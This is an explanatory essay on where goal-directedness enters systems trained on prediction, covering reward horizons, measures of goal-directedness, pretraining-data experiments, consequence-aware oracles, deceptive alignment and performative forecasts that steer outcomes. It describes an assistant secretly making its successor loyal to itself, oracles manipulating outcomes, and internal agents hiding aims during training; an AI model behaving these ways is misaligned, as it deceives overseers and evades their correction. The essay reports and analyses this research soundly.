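# Where goal-directedness enters systems trained mainly on prediction

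## What separates making predictions from pursuing a goal?

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown from observed data, such as tomorrow's rain from this morning's air pressure, or the next word of a text from the words before it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, start out as next-word predictors. Developers train them on an enormous body of text, adjusting them until they predict each next word well. At that stage the model has nothing to decide, because the text already exists and the model's predictions don't change it.

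Most useful predictors also make decisions. A model may select the examples it learns from, the documents it searches for, or the questions it tries to answer. Each of these is a *choice point*, where a system selects among options as well as outputting a prediction. Choice points interest researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to keep AI systems doing what their designers intend. Training at a choice point can produce a system that steers towards an outcome, and whether it does depends a good deal on how the training scores the choice.

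### A forecaster and its archive

Suppose a weather service builds a program to forecast rain for one town. The service has twenty years of daily records, each listing the morning's instrument readings and whether it rained that day. The program takes the morning's readings and outputs a probability of rain.

Training needs a measure of how wrong each forecast was, called the *prediction loss*. A common choice is the surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave rain a 70% chance and rain fell, the loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36. If the day stayed dry, the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20. Language models learn from the same quantity. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes their basic training as lowering the average surprise at each next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of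 one.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting numbers in the forecaster called parameters. For each day in the archive, the training code works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest case, the program computes a score *z*, and a standard S-shaped function turns *z* into a probability *p*. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is then *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. If the forecast is 0.7 and it rains, the slope is −0.3. A step size of 0.1 then raises *z* by 0.03, which moves the forecast for such a morning from 70% to about 70.6%. The code goes through the whole archive many times.

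The average loss never reaches zero, because weather is uncertain. If rain follows 30% of the mornings that look a certain way, the best available forecast for them is 30%, and its average loss is 0.61. A forecast of 50% would average 0.69. The 0.08 difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Levine points out is the only part of the average loss that the model can affect. The rest comes from the unpredictability of the data. Training therefore pushes forecasts towards the frequencies in the archive, and the loss has no term for anything that happened because of a forecast.

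### What changes when the program chooses

Now the service lets the program choose which weather station to read. There are ten around the town, and the budget covers one reading each morning.

The rule by which it picks is its *policy*. Levine writes this as π(*a* | *h*), the probability of taking action *a* given the history *h* of everything observed and done so far. Training the policy raises a difficulty that training the forecast did not. The archive records whether it rained, so it holds the right answer to the forecasting question. It holds no right answer to the question of which station to read. What the service can do is let the program pick a station, make its forecast, and see how well the forecast turned out. It can then give the selection a *reward*, a score for what followed from it, and use that score to make similar selections more or less likely. (Policy gradients, a family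 of training methods, do exactly this.)

A loss compares an output with a given answer, while a reward scores a selection by what followed. In the rain example, the reward can be the day's loss with its sign flipped, so the difference lies in how the system's output affects that number. If the program had forecast 60% instead of 70%, the rain would have been the same and a formula would give the new loss. The archive therefore in effect gives the loss of every forecast the program might have made. Choosing a different station would have produced different data and led to a different forecast, but the service learns the result only for the station the program read. The reward depends on everything the selection caused, including through routes nobody at the weather service had in mind.

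So far the program's score has depended only on the next day. A learner with this one-step *horizon* is *myopic*, meaning that consequences beyond the step do not count towards its score. Suppose the service instead rewards the program for its accuracy over a ninety-day season. This is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise the expected sum of its future rewards (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). The sum is usually discounted, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

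Some invented figures show the effect of the longer horizon. Station A gives forecasts with an average loss of 0.50. Station B has a new, uncalibrated instrument, so its forecasts have a loss of 0.60 for the first ten days the program reads it. By then the program has learned the instrument's quirks, and the loss stays at 0.45 from then on. Under the daily score, the program chooses A every day and never reads B for long enough to benefit. Under an undiscounted seasonal score, the total loss over ninety days is 45 for A and 42 for B, and B is better for any horizon longer than thirty days. A program that finds the better seasonal policy accepts worse forecasts at first to get better ones later, and the most natural way to explain its first ten choices is by an outcome that has not happened yet.

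### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's selections are explained by the outcomes they bring about. A thermostat has a little of it. Levine's survey places the thermostat at the bottom of a scale that runs through chess engines up to people, and tests how little it has by supposing that someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. Each drop in temperature then triggers more cooling, and the room gets steadily colder. A system that kept the room warm despite such a change would more plausibly be pursuing warmth.

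The mathematics of prediction can express goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine also covers, represents a goal as a probability distribution over observations. The agent chooses actions partly to make its future observations unsurprising under that distribution. For example, if an animal's goal distribution is concentrated around a body temperature of 37°C, being cold is surprising under it, so the animal moves somewhere warm. Both perception and action reduce quantities built from surprise. Action does so by changing the world to fit the goal, whereas perception, the only one available to the archive forecaster, changes beliefs to fit the world.

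LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, builds a broader account of agency around this distinction. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as resting on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred one. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. According to the paper, removing any one of them greatly reduces the risk. For example, a very capable system with no preferences has no reason to use its affordances towards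 any particular outcome.

On this account, the archive forecaster has some intelligence, almost no affordances and no goal-directedness. Letting it choose a station adds an affordance. The seasonal reward adds pressure towards goal-directedness, because the program now scores higher if it influences its own future.

One of LawZero's examples fits this distinction less well. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a classifier trained in the ordinary way has no preference, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does. If a rain forecaster's training counts errors on rainy days twice, its best forecast for mornings with a true frequency of 30% becomes 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Somebody chose to bias this forecaster, but it still doesn't select anything for its consequences, and raising the forecast doesn't make rain more likely. It seems better to keep "goal-directed" for selections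 explained by their consequences, and to call the double-weighted forecaster slanted.

The same paper allows that a language model with no preferences as a predictor can become goal-directed through further training, or through a *scaffold*, ordinary program code that calls the model and acts on its outputs. People often write about people pursuing goals, so a model that continues such text can supply the next move of a character with a goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore distinguish predicting what agents do from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. Pursuing goals seems to depend more on prediction than prediction does on pursuing goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive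 model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. The result gives no reason to think that prediction requires goals.

### Can anyone measure it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a system is, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The method models cheese-seekers at every level of competence, giving each the most random behaviour that achieves that level. The mouse's score is the accuracy of the model that best predicts its behaviour, minus the accuracy of pure guessing. For the 80% mouse, the best model has an expected log probability of −0.50 and guessing has −0.69, so the mouse's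 goal-directedness towards cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A decision with no causal path to an outcome scores zero for that outcome. So the archive forecaster has no goal-directedness towards rain, which seems right. It would score high for its own accuracy, since the forecast affects that accuracy, but this seems much less informative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a flexible enough set of candidate goals, any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. The score is therefore informative only when the analyst picks sensible outcomes to test.

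A different worry is that a system may fail at a task from lack of ability and not from lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They measure the relevant skills in isolation, simulate how well a model would do if it used them fully, and compare this with what it did:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (return at full use of its skills − random return)

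In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure each block as often as it likes with a tool that has random error. Every model tested took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job, and most then built worse towers than their skills allowed. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 and have long been superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the task resembles the station problem, which also involves deciding how much effort to put into gathering information before committing to an answer.

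Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures reveal only how well a formal model fits a system, and no objective property of the system itself. Some of their cases are technical. If every move in the mouse's grid ends in the same black hole, random wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit of the black hole. This is only a limited problem for the measure, because it gives every such mouse a score of zero. Their point about the granularity of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after cheese, this piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in the grid fits all three. Similarly, "make accurate forecasts" and "keep the recorded loss low" describe the seasonal forecaster equally well until the rain gauge breaks and accurate forecasts no longer keep the recorded loss low.

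Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments work in its training population. It must now choose between them for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different internal models fit all of the AI's past observations but lead to opposite choices, so its past behaviour doesn't rule out either treatment. The paper also proves when behaviour can rule out a choice.

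Rajcic and Søgaard tried to identify a network's goal by looking inside it, and failed. They trained up to a thousand small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that goals have no unique internal signature. The evidence is weak, because networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which makes raw weights a poor place to look, and because sorting points into two classes is barely a goal.

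In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grid mazes to a goal square, one move at a time, with the whole maze in view. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

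They then trained small networks, called probes, to decode the maze from the model's internal activations. The best probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal roughly where they were. The decoded maze made it possible to test whether the model's mistakes were reasonable given its own map, which behaviour alone cannot show. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the decoded one. After the model had reasoned, probes could also decode its next move 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing, but they decoded whole five-move plans correctly only about 7% of the time.

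This answers part of the objection, since a decoded map that accounts for many of the errors is more than an observer's convenient description of the behaviour, but it is not decisive. Across all moves, the single best decoded map explained the model's actions slightly worse than the real maze did (about 83% against 87%), which Arghal and colleagues attribute to blurred positions in the map. When they altered the activations to test whether the moves would change accordingly, single-layer changes at the positions they had probed had no effect. The moves changed as expected only when they altered all layers at once, and only at certain positions, so whether the map causes the behaviour remains an open question.

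The goal in these mazes also came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments on deception in language models, arguing that when an objective supplied from outside already explains a model's behaviour, that behaviour cannot show that the model has an objective of its own. Knowing the reward is also not enough to tell what a system has learned to pursue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a video-game experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that usually sat at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

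### Three questions for a choice point

The measurement dispute will probably not end soon. The training set-up is much easier to inspect than the goal, and it shows where pressure towards a goal could come from, though not how that pressure affected the system. Three questions about the set-up apply to any choice point.

Training may score a choice by comparing it with an answer fixed beforehand or by rewarding what followed. The choice may also go unscored, as when a programmer writes the selection rule by hand. If nobody trains the station-picking rule, it may be good or bad, but reward has not shaped a policy.

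The daily and seasonal forecasters have the same stations and the same measure of accuracy. They behave differently only because one is scored past the thirtieth day. A longer horizon makes it worth giving something up now to be in a better position later, and much of what worries alignment researchers, such as a system gathering resources or hiding its intentions, involves that trade-off.

One difference is what the system's choices can affect. When a weather forecasting program chooses which station to read, it changes the data it has but cannot change the weather. Over a season, its choices might also affect which instruments the weather service maintains, if the service looks after the ones in use, and a reward calculated over the whole season would include the benefit. A language model that chooses its next action on a computer with an internet connection can affect files, accounts and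 people, and a reward based on what follows will reinforce whichever of those effects happen to raise the score.

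## Can training on a fixed dataset give a model goals of its own?

In the simplest case, a developer trains a next-word predictor on a large body of text, with the content and order fixed in advance. Because the data are fixed, training does not reward the model for making the world easier to predict, which people have long worried such systems might learn to do.

### Why training doesn't reward an easier world

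Write the stored words as *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. The loss is the sum of the model's surprises:

*L* = −ln *p*(*x*₁) − ln *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) − ln *p*(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) − …

The model's parameters affect every predicted probability *p* but none of the stored words *x*. At each position, the training code uses the stored words, rather than the model's earlier guesses, as context. An output can therefore change only its own term in the sum.

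Suppose the stored text reads "The EU will pass corn laws". The model's best estimate gives "corn" a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.61, and then gives "laws" 75%, for a loss of 0.29. Suppose the model instead shifts probability towards a strange word that, if it ever appeared, would be followed by a long and very predictable string of zeros. If that leaves 5% for "corn", the loss on "corn" rises to 3.00. The next word in the file is still "laws", and its loss is still 0.29. In the weather example, Station B made up for ten days of worse forecasts with better ones later. Here the zeros never appear, so no later reduction in loss offsets the increase on "corn", and the gradient raises the probability of "corn".

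Training on a fixed dataset can still reward one kind of foresight, which is working something out before it is needed. In the transformer networks behind most language models, the calculations at one word feed into those at later words of the same passage, so early calculations can help the model predict later words. This foresight improves the model's predictions without changing the text being predicted.

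Self-supervised learning trains a system to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest. Each update is retrospective: it changes the model in a way that would have made the correct answer more likely. Steven Byrnes therefore argued in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) that if a model happened to develop a strategy of seeking data that is easy to predict, later updates would be as likely to discard the strategy as to keep it.

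In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, written two years later, Byrnes added that the way developers calculate the gradient also matters. On some computers, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A model's calculations could happen to do this and overwrite the stored answer with an easier one. Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates the gradient from the intended steps of the calculation, which don't include the memory fault, so the gradient wouldn't push the model towards repeating it. A trial-and-error method that keeps any change that lowers the measured loss would keep the fault and refine it.

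All this concerns what training rewards. People then use the trained model on inputs that weren't in the dataset, and goals might still appear when it responds to them.

### Goals that come in with the text

Much of the text in a training dataset records people pursuing goals. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a model of the world plus a "camera", meaning the whole process by which events become training text. Representing what a person wants and how they would try to get it helps the model predict what they write next. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a good predictor to contain the machinery for long-term planning, even though it is trained only to predict the next word.

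A prompt then works like an observation, and the model continues it as its probable source would. The likeliest source of an exceptionally strong chess game was a human in 1990 but a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a prompt for a complete solution to AI alignment, dated a year from now. Humans are unlikely to write that document in time, so its most probable author may be an advanced AI system, perhaps one trying to manipulate its readers. The training text needn't contain any examples of such a system, as long as the model assigns some probability to its existence. The predictor needn't be superhuman either, since even a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would be a bad source of advice.

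Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained to imitate people would be an extremely poor imitation if it gained total control over humanity and accepted human extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. They extend this argument to a model continuing a story about an AI takeover, since the human author it imitates can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out.

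This seems right for a model trained only on what people wrote, but the web now contains a good deal of AI-written text, so a model trained to predict it no longer imitates only humans. A faithful imitator of humans could also do harm short of extinction, such as fraud and blackmail, because people do these things.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide evidence from models that had received no reward training. They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on roughly 550 billion tokens, changing only what the text contained about AI. In two versions they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. They then put each model in the role of an AI assistant and offered it two actions in each of some 4,000 scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor. It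 can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the assistant's own values while it appears to follow the specification. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many different goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The models chose it at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
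|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% are weak evidence of a tendency towards misalignment. The fall to 9% is much better evidence that text alone can give a model strong tendencies, especially since the rate was also low in scenarios that no added document covered. Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the version trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. Surprisingly, the version trained on documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than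 the ordinary version, so models don't simply adopt the behaviour they read about.

These are single multiple-choice answers, and Tice and colleagues describe them as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant would behave, which is consistent with imitation. Imitation may also explain why GPT-OSS-20B kept fetching the useless key in its mazes.

Reasoning ability can also be present before reward training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model, which has had only predictive training, can do almost as well as its reinforcement-trained counterpart if someone chooses the first two tokens of its answer. So the appearance of a behaviour after reward training doesn't prove that reward training created the ability.

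It remains unclear whose goals these are. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a post by the AI company Anthropic, describes a range of views. At one end, the assistant is like a character in a simulation, which the network runs as neutrally as an operating system runs a program. At the other end, an outer agent in the network plays the assistant to serve its own purposes. Anthropic is unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character accounts for. Imitation explains how a character could have goals, but an outer agent would have to arise in some other way.

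### When different policies fit the same data

A fixed dataset doesn't always determine what a model will do in situations the data doesn't cover. For example, the medical AI's past behaviour didn't determine which treatment it would choose. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes study this problem for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

Consider two rules that a rain forecaster might learn. Under one, it works out the probability of rain, *p*, as if its forecast had no effect on anything, and reports *p*. Under the other, it reports whichever number *q* has the best expected score, allowing for anything that announcing *q* might cause. In the archive, announcing *q* causes nothing. The expected score is then

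*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*),

which is highest exactly when *q* = *p*. Both rules therefore give the same forecast for every day in the archive and have the same loss, and more archive data will never separate them. They can give different answers after deployment, when people act on a prediction and so change the chance that it comes true.

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting, and *consequence-aware* if it doesn't. The forecaster that reports *p* is consequence-blind, and the one that searches for the best *q* is consequence-aware.

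Consequence-aware oracles could behave quite differently from one another. One that maximised its total accuracy over every question it will ever receive would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimised its total error would do best if people stopped asking. An oracle that aimed for its predictions to turn out right in hindsight would use any later opportunity to make them come true. Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that takes account of copies of itself, which might give a slightly worse answer now because similar oracles, reasoning the same way, would then give answers that help it. All of these oracles could match the honest forecaster exactly on stored data.

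Which rule the forecaster learns then depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of solutions it tends to find. One reason to expect honest reporting is that it is simpler. Both rules require the forecaster to work out *p*, but searching for the best *q* takes further calculation that brought no benefit in training. Rubi and Johannes also think it at least plausible that training produces myopic oracles by default. But they think a fully consequence-blind oracle is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that would make one more likely. Their pessimism conflicts slightly with the simplicity argument, and they have no experiments to decide between the two. LawZero has since tried to bound the risk of a dangerous predictor.

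### Search inside the network

A network might also run its own search while making a prediction. Researchers call a learned process of this kind a *mesa-optimiser*. Hubinger and colleagues think any competent predictor probably contains one in some form, because it can't model the whole world in detail and has to select what is worth modelling for each prediction.

Byrnes argues that most such searches are harmless. For example, a network might try several ways of guessing the next word, rate each by some internal criterion, and use the one that scores highest. If the criterion doesn't track accuracy well, the network makes bad guesses until further training corrects it. He worries only about steps in the calculation that occur because of their expected effects outside the calculation, such as effects on the hardware or on readers.

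Cohen and Hutter examine an argument, which they trace to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that a search could develop that kind of aim. Good prediction requires deciding what to think about. Those decisions serve the goal of accuracy, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over everyone and everything. On this argument, whatever part of the network directs its attention would eventually seek that control.

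Cohen and Hutter reply that the attention-directing part has only seen its choices affect the calculation, up to the moment when the network outputs its prediction. A model of consequences that stops there fits all of its experience. A model in which its choices also change things on Earth needs an extra account of how they do so, with no observations to support it. The part should therefore learn the simpler model, which gives it no reason to look for ways to affect anything outside the calculation. To the objection that a network that understands the Earth already understands the computer it runs on, Cohen and Hutter respond that such knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. Making a choice also requires considering the options not taken, and a description of the Earth doesn't specify how each option would take effect there.

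*Deceptive alignment* is the most serious version of the worry. An internal agent with an unrelated aim would predict well during training so that training leaves it intact, then pursue its aim after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues think prediction is a comparatively safe objective here, because a network that already models the world needs very little extra to specify "predict the data" and far more to specify "satisfy human preferences". The more an objective takes to specify, the greater the advantage of a deceptive agent with a simple aim. They are less sure how simple the rule is for what counts as the data in new situations. An honest predictor has to store that rule, whereas a deceptive agent could work out as needed which answer would gain it the most power.

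Cohen and Hutter also argue that gradient descent should gradually remove the agent from a deceptive network. Some part of the network must do the predicting, and during training the agent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's output every time. Training could replace the agent with a constant without reducing accuracy, and the agent's parameters would lower the loss more if they helped with prediction. Cohen and Hutter don't consider this conclusive. Some networks use the same parameters for several jobs, which complicates the argument, though Cohen and Hutter think a version of it still holds.

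A commenter on Byrnes's later post raised a different objection, that training might produce a deceptive network without ever rewarding deception, if that were the simplest network that predicts well. Byrnes replied that a robot trained by reinforcement learning needs to plan in the real world, but a text predictor doesn't, so a network without that ability should be simpler and predict just as well. The commenter suspected that a network with the abilities prediction does need would also be able to plan.

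The commenter seems to have the stronger argument on this narrow point. Predicting people who plan requires some representation of planning, and base models can already reason well when given the right opening words. But a network can use this machinery to predict what a planner would write without using it to choose its own outputs for their effects. Neither Tice and colleagues nor the work on opening words tested whether models choose outputs this way.

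### A safe question-answering system, and why Byrnes moved on

In 2019 Byrnes hoped that self-supervised learning could lead to safe oracles even at the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or beyond. Under the restrictions he proposed, developers would choose the data and their order beforehand, then freeze the model after training. The system would only answer questions, so it couldn't request more data or run simulation software. People would get answers through its ordinary ability to fill in missing text, rather than through a newly trained interface.

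They would also ask only about imagined worlds without AGI, for example how someone in such a world might design a better solar cell. This avoids asking the system about the effects of its own answers, and steers it towards solutions that people would look for. Hubinger and colleagues later similarly advised having models predict humans working in the absence of AI. Byrnes also liked that nobody would have to reward the system for good answers, which is difficult when nobody knows the answers to the most important questions.

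He became less confident within weeks. *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* describes how a system could fail when its answers affect its later inputs, for instance if developers give it papers about whichever solar-cell material it names. To predict the next word, a good model represents the longer context, much as a television viewer who sees an advert break start can predict the next few minutes. Suppose the model calculates that answering X would lead to Y, and Y seems improbable. It should raise its estimate of Y. If it mistakenly lowers its estimate of X instead, it has begun to choose answers partly for their effects.

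A commenter replied that gradient descent would discourage any output that was a bad prediction at that position, even if it made later predictions easier. Byrnes agreed that training would not reward the manipulation itself, but thought it could still arise as a side effect of habits that usually help prediction. In his later post, he regarded it as one reasoning error among many and expected it to fade with training.

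Byrnes moved on mainly because he came to think that predictive learning alone won't produce AGI. In the design he then considered plausible, a predictive model of the world is one component of a larger system, and a planner trained by reinforcement learning uses it to decide what to do. Proving that the predictive component is harmless would be only "an infinitesimal step" towards showing that the whole system is. Developers now routinely train language models on prediction first and then add reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues think this second stage might lead a model to choose its own actions using the machinery it developed to predict goal-seeking people. A model rewarded for helpfulness, for example, might start by predicting a helpful person. Training could then remove every part of that prediction except the process that searches for ways to get what the person wants.

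## What happens when a prediction changes the thing it predicts?

The rain forecaster's predictions could not change its archive, but people often react to predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender that rates an applicant as risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. A forecast of heavy traffic can instead reduce the traffic if drivers read it and take another road.

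Any number a performative forecaster announces will affect the outcome. The forecaster could therefore in principle improve its score by changing the outcome instead of its forecast, even if nobody meant to give it that choice.

### A forecast that can sink a bank

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *p* that a certain bank will fail this year. Depositors read the forecast and some of them withdraw their money, so that the true chance of failure becomes

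*q* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*.

If the forecaster announces 0, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it announces 1, the chance is 80%.

A *fixed point* is a prediction that is still correct after the forecaster announces it. Here that means *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is true only when *p* is 50%. Any other prediction is wrong once people have read it. For example, announcing 30% makes the true chance 38%.

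Forecasters usually earn their scores under a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes, and under a strictly proper rule every other report does worse. The logarithmic loss used to train language models is strictly proper. So is the squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. For the bank, the expected squared error is

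*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = 0.2 + 0.2*p*(1 − *p*).

This equals 0.25 at the fixed point and only 0.20 at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. The honest report is in fact the worst one available. To see why, split the expected error into a penalty for misreporting, (*p* − *q*)², and a remainder that comes from the unpredictability of the outcome, *q*(1 − *q*):

| Announced *p* | True chance *q* | Misreporting | Unpredictability | Expected error |
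|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Announcing 0 adds 0.04 to the forecaster's penalty because the forecast is wrong, but subtracts 0.09 because the announcement makes the bank's fate easier to predict. In the archive, the forecaster could not change how predictable outcomes were.

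The score also doesn't measure whether a forecast helps or harms the bank. Announcing certain failure has the same expected error as announcing certain survival, 0.20, but makes the bank four times as likely to fail. If the bank were slightly weaker, with *q* = 0.25 + 0.6*p*, announcing certain failure would score best, with an expected error of 0.15 compared with 0.25 for announcing certain survival. The bank would then fail 85% of the time.

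The logarithmic loss favors extreme forecasts less strongly, because a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 risks an infinite penalty. For the original bank, the best forecasts are about 16.5% and 83.5%, which produce true chances of about 30% and 70%, so the forecasts are still inaccurate and still influence the outcome.

### Why refitting ends at the honest forecast

Now suppose the forecaster never works out its best report. It covers many similar banks, announces a failure probability of 0.8 for each, and waits a year. About 68% fail, so it refits to the new data and announces 0.68. The next year 60.8% fail, and the year after that about 56.5%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

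Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data it produced leaves it unchanged. In the bank example, only a prediction of 0.5 is stable. They prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without such conditions, retraining may not converge. For example, if announcing *p* brought in a rescue that made the true chance 1 − *p*, refitting would move the prediction back and forth between 0.8 and 0.2 for ever.

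*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest expected loss of any model available. The bank is a simple case. Refitting moves the forecaster from 0.8, where the expected error is 0.232, to 0.5, where it is 0.25, so the process isn't seeking a low error.

The same difference appears in a single training step. When the announced forecast is 0.4, the true chance is 0.44. Ordinary gradient descent treats the year's outcomes as fixed and moves the forecast up towards 0.44. An optimiser that also accounts for the announcement's effect on the outcomes moves the forecast down, eventually to 0, because the expected error falls as *p* falls. Training therefore favours steering only if the optimiser accounts for this effect.

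According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), refitting and ordinary gradient descent lead to fixed points under suitable conditions, while policy gradients lead to the best-scoring report. Policy gradients reinforce any report that scores well, whether it was accurate or made the outcome predictable. Even when the inner training is ordinary, an outer search can bring steering back. Developers who try many learning algorithms and keep the one with the best total score over a long run favour algorithms that steer, and experiments with small learners have produced this effect.

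*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds some routes that involve no such search by the developers. Competition between companies could select for forecasters that make their own predictions come true. A model might also search internally over possible predictions and choose by expected score, or it might learn from historical data alone and then generalise badly once it knows that people are listening. The consequence-aware oracles showed that ordinary training doesn't rule out the last two, even though it doesn't reward them. Removing the training signal is still a substantial protection, and Bengio and colleagues' design requires that no effect of a deployed answer ever feeds back into training.

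An honest forecast can also do harm. If the bank would have had a 30% chance of failing with no forecast, honestly announcing 50% makes failure considerably more likely. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that systems that make self-fulfilling predictions place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators, and that fairness researchers have paid them little attention.

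### How far can the best report lie from the honest one?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how general the bank result is by letting the announcement affect the outcome through an arbitrary function. They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are worlds with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better than the fixed point.

Such worlds are also typical. For a reaction drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, with probability one no fixed point strictly between the extremes is a best-scoring report. This happens because the penalty for a small misreport grows with the square of its size, while the benefit of shifting the outcome usually grows in proportion to the shift. For the weaker bank, the honest report is 0.625. Announcing 0.635 instead makes the true chance 0.631. The penalty for the misreport is 0.000016, but the shift reduces the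 unpredictability by about 0.0015, nearly a hundred times as much.

The paper then bounds the gap between the best-scoring report and the truth it produces:

gap ≤ (influence of the announcement × steepness of the score) / curvature of the score.

Influence is the most that the true probabilities can move per unit change in the announcement, which is 0.6 for the bank. Steepness measures how fast an honest forecaster's expected score changes as the outcome becomes more or less predictable, so it represents the incentive to steer the outcome. Curvature measures how sharply the scoring rule penalizes misreporting. With two outcomes and squared error, the gap between the announced and true probabilities can be at most half the influence. For the bank that limit is 0.3, and the actual gap is 0.2. Under logarithmic loss the limit is about 0.22 times the influence, or 0.13 for the bank, and the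 gap reaches it at the best report of 16.5%.

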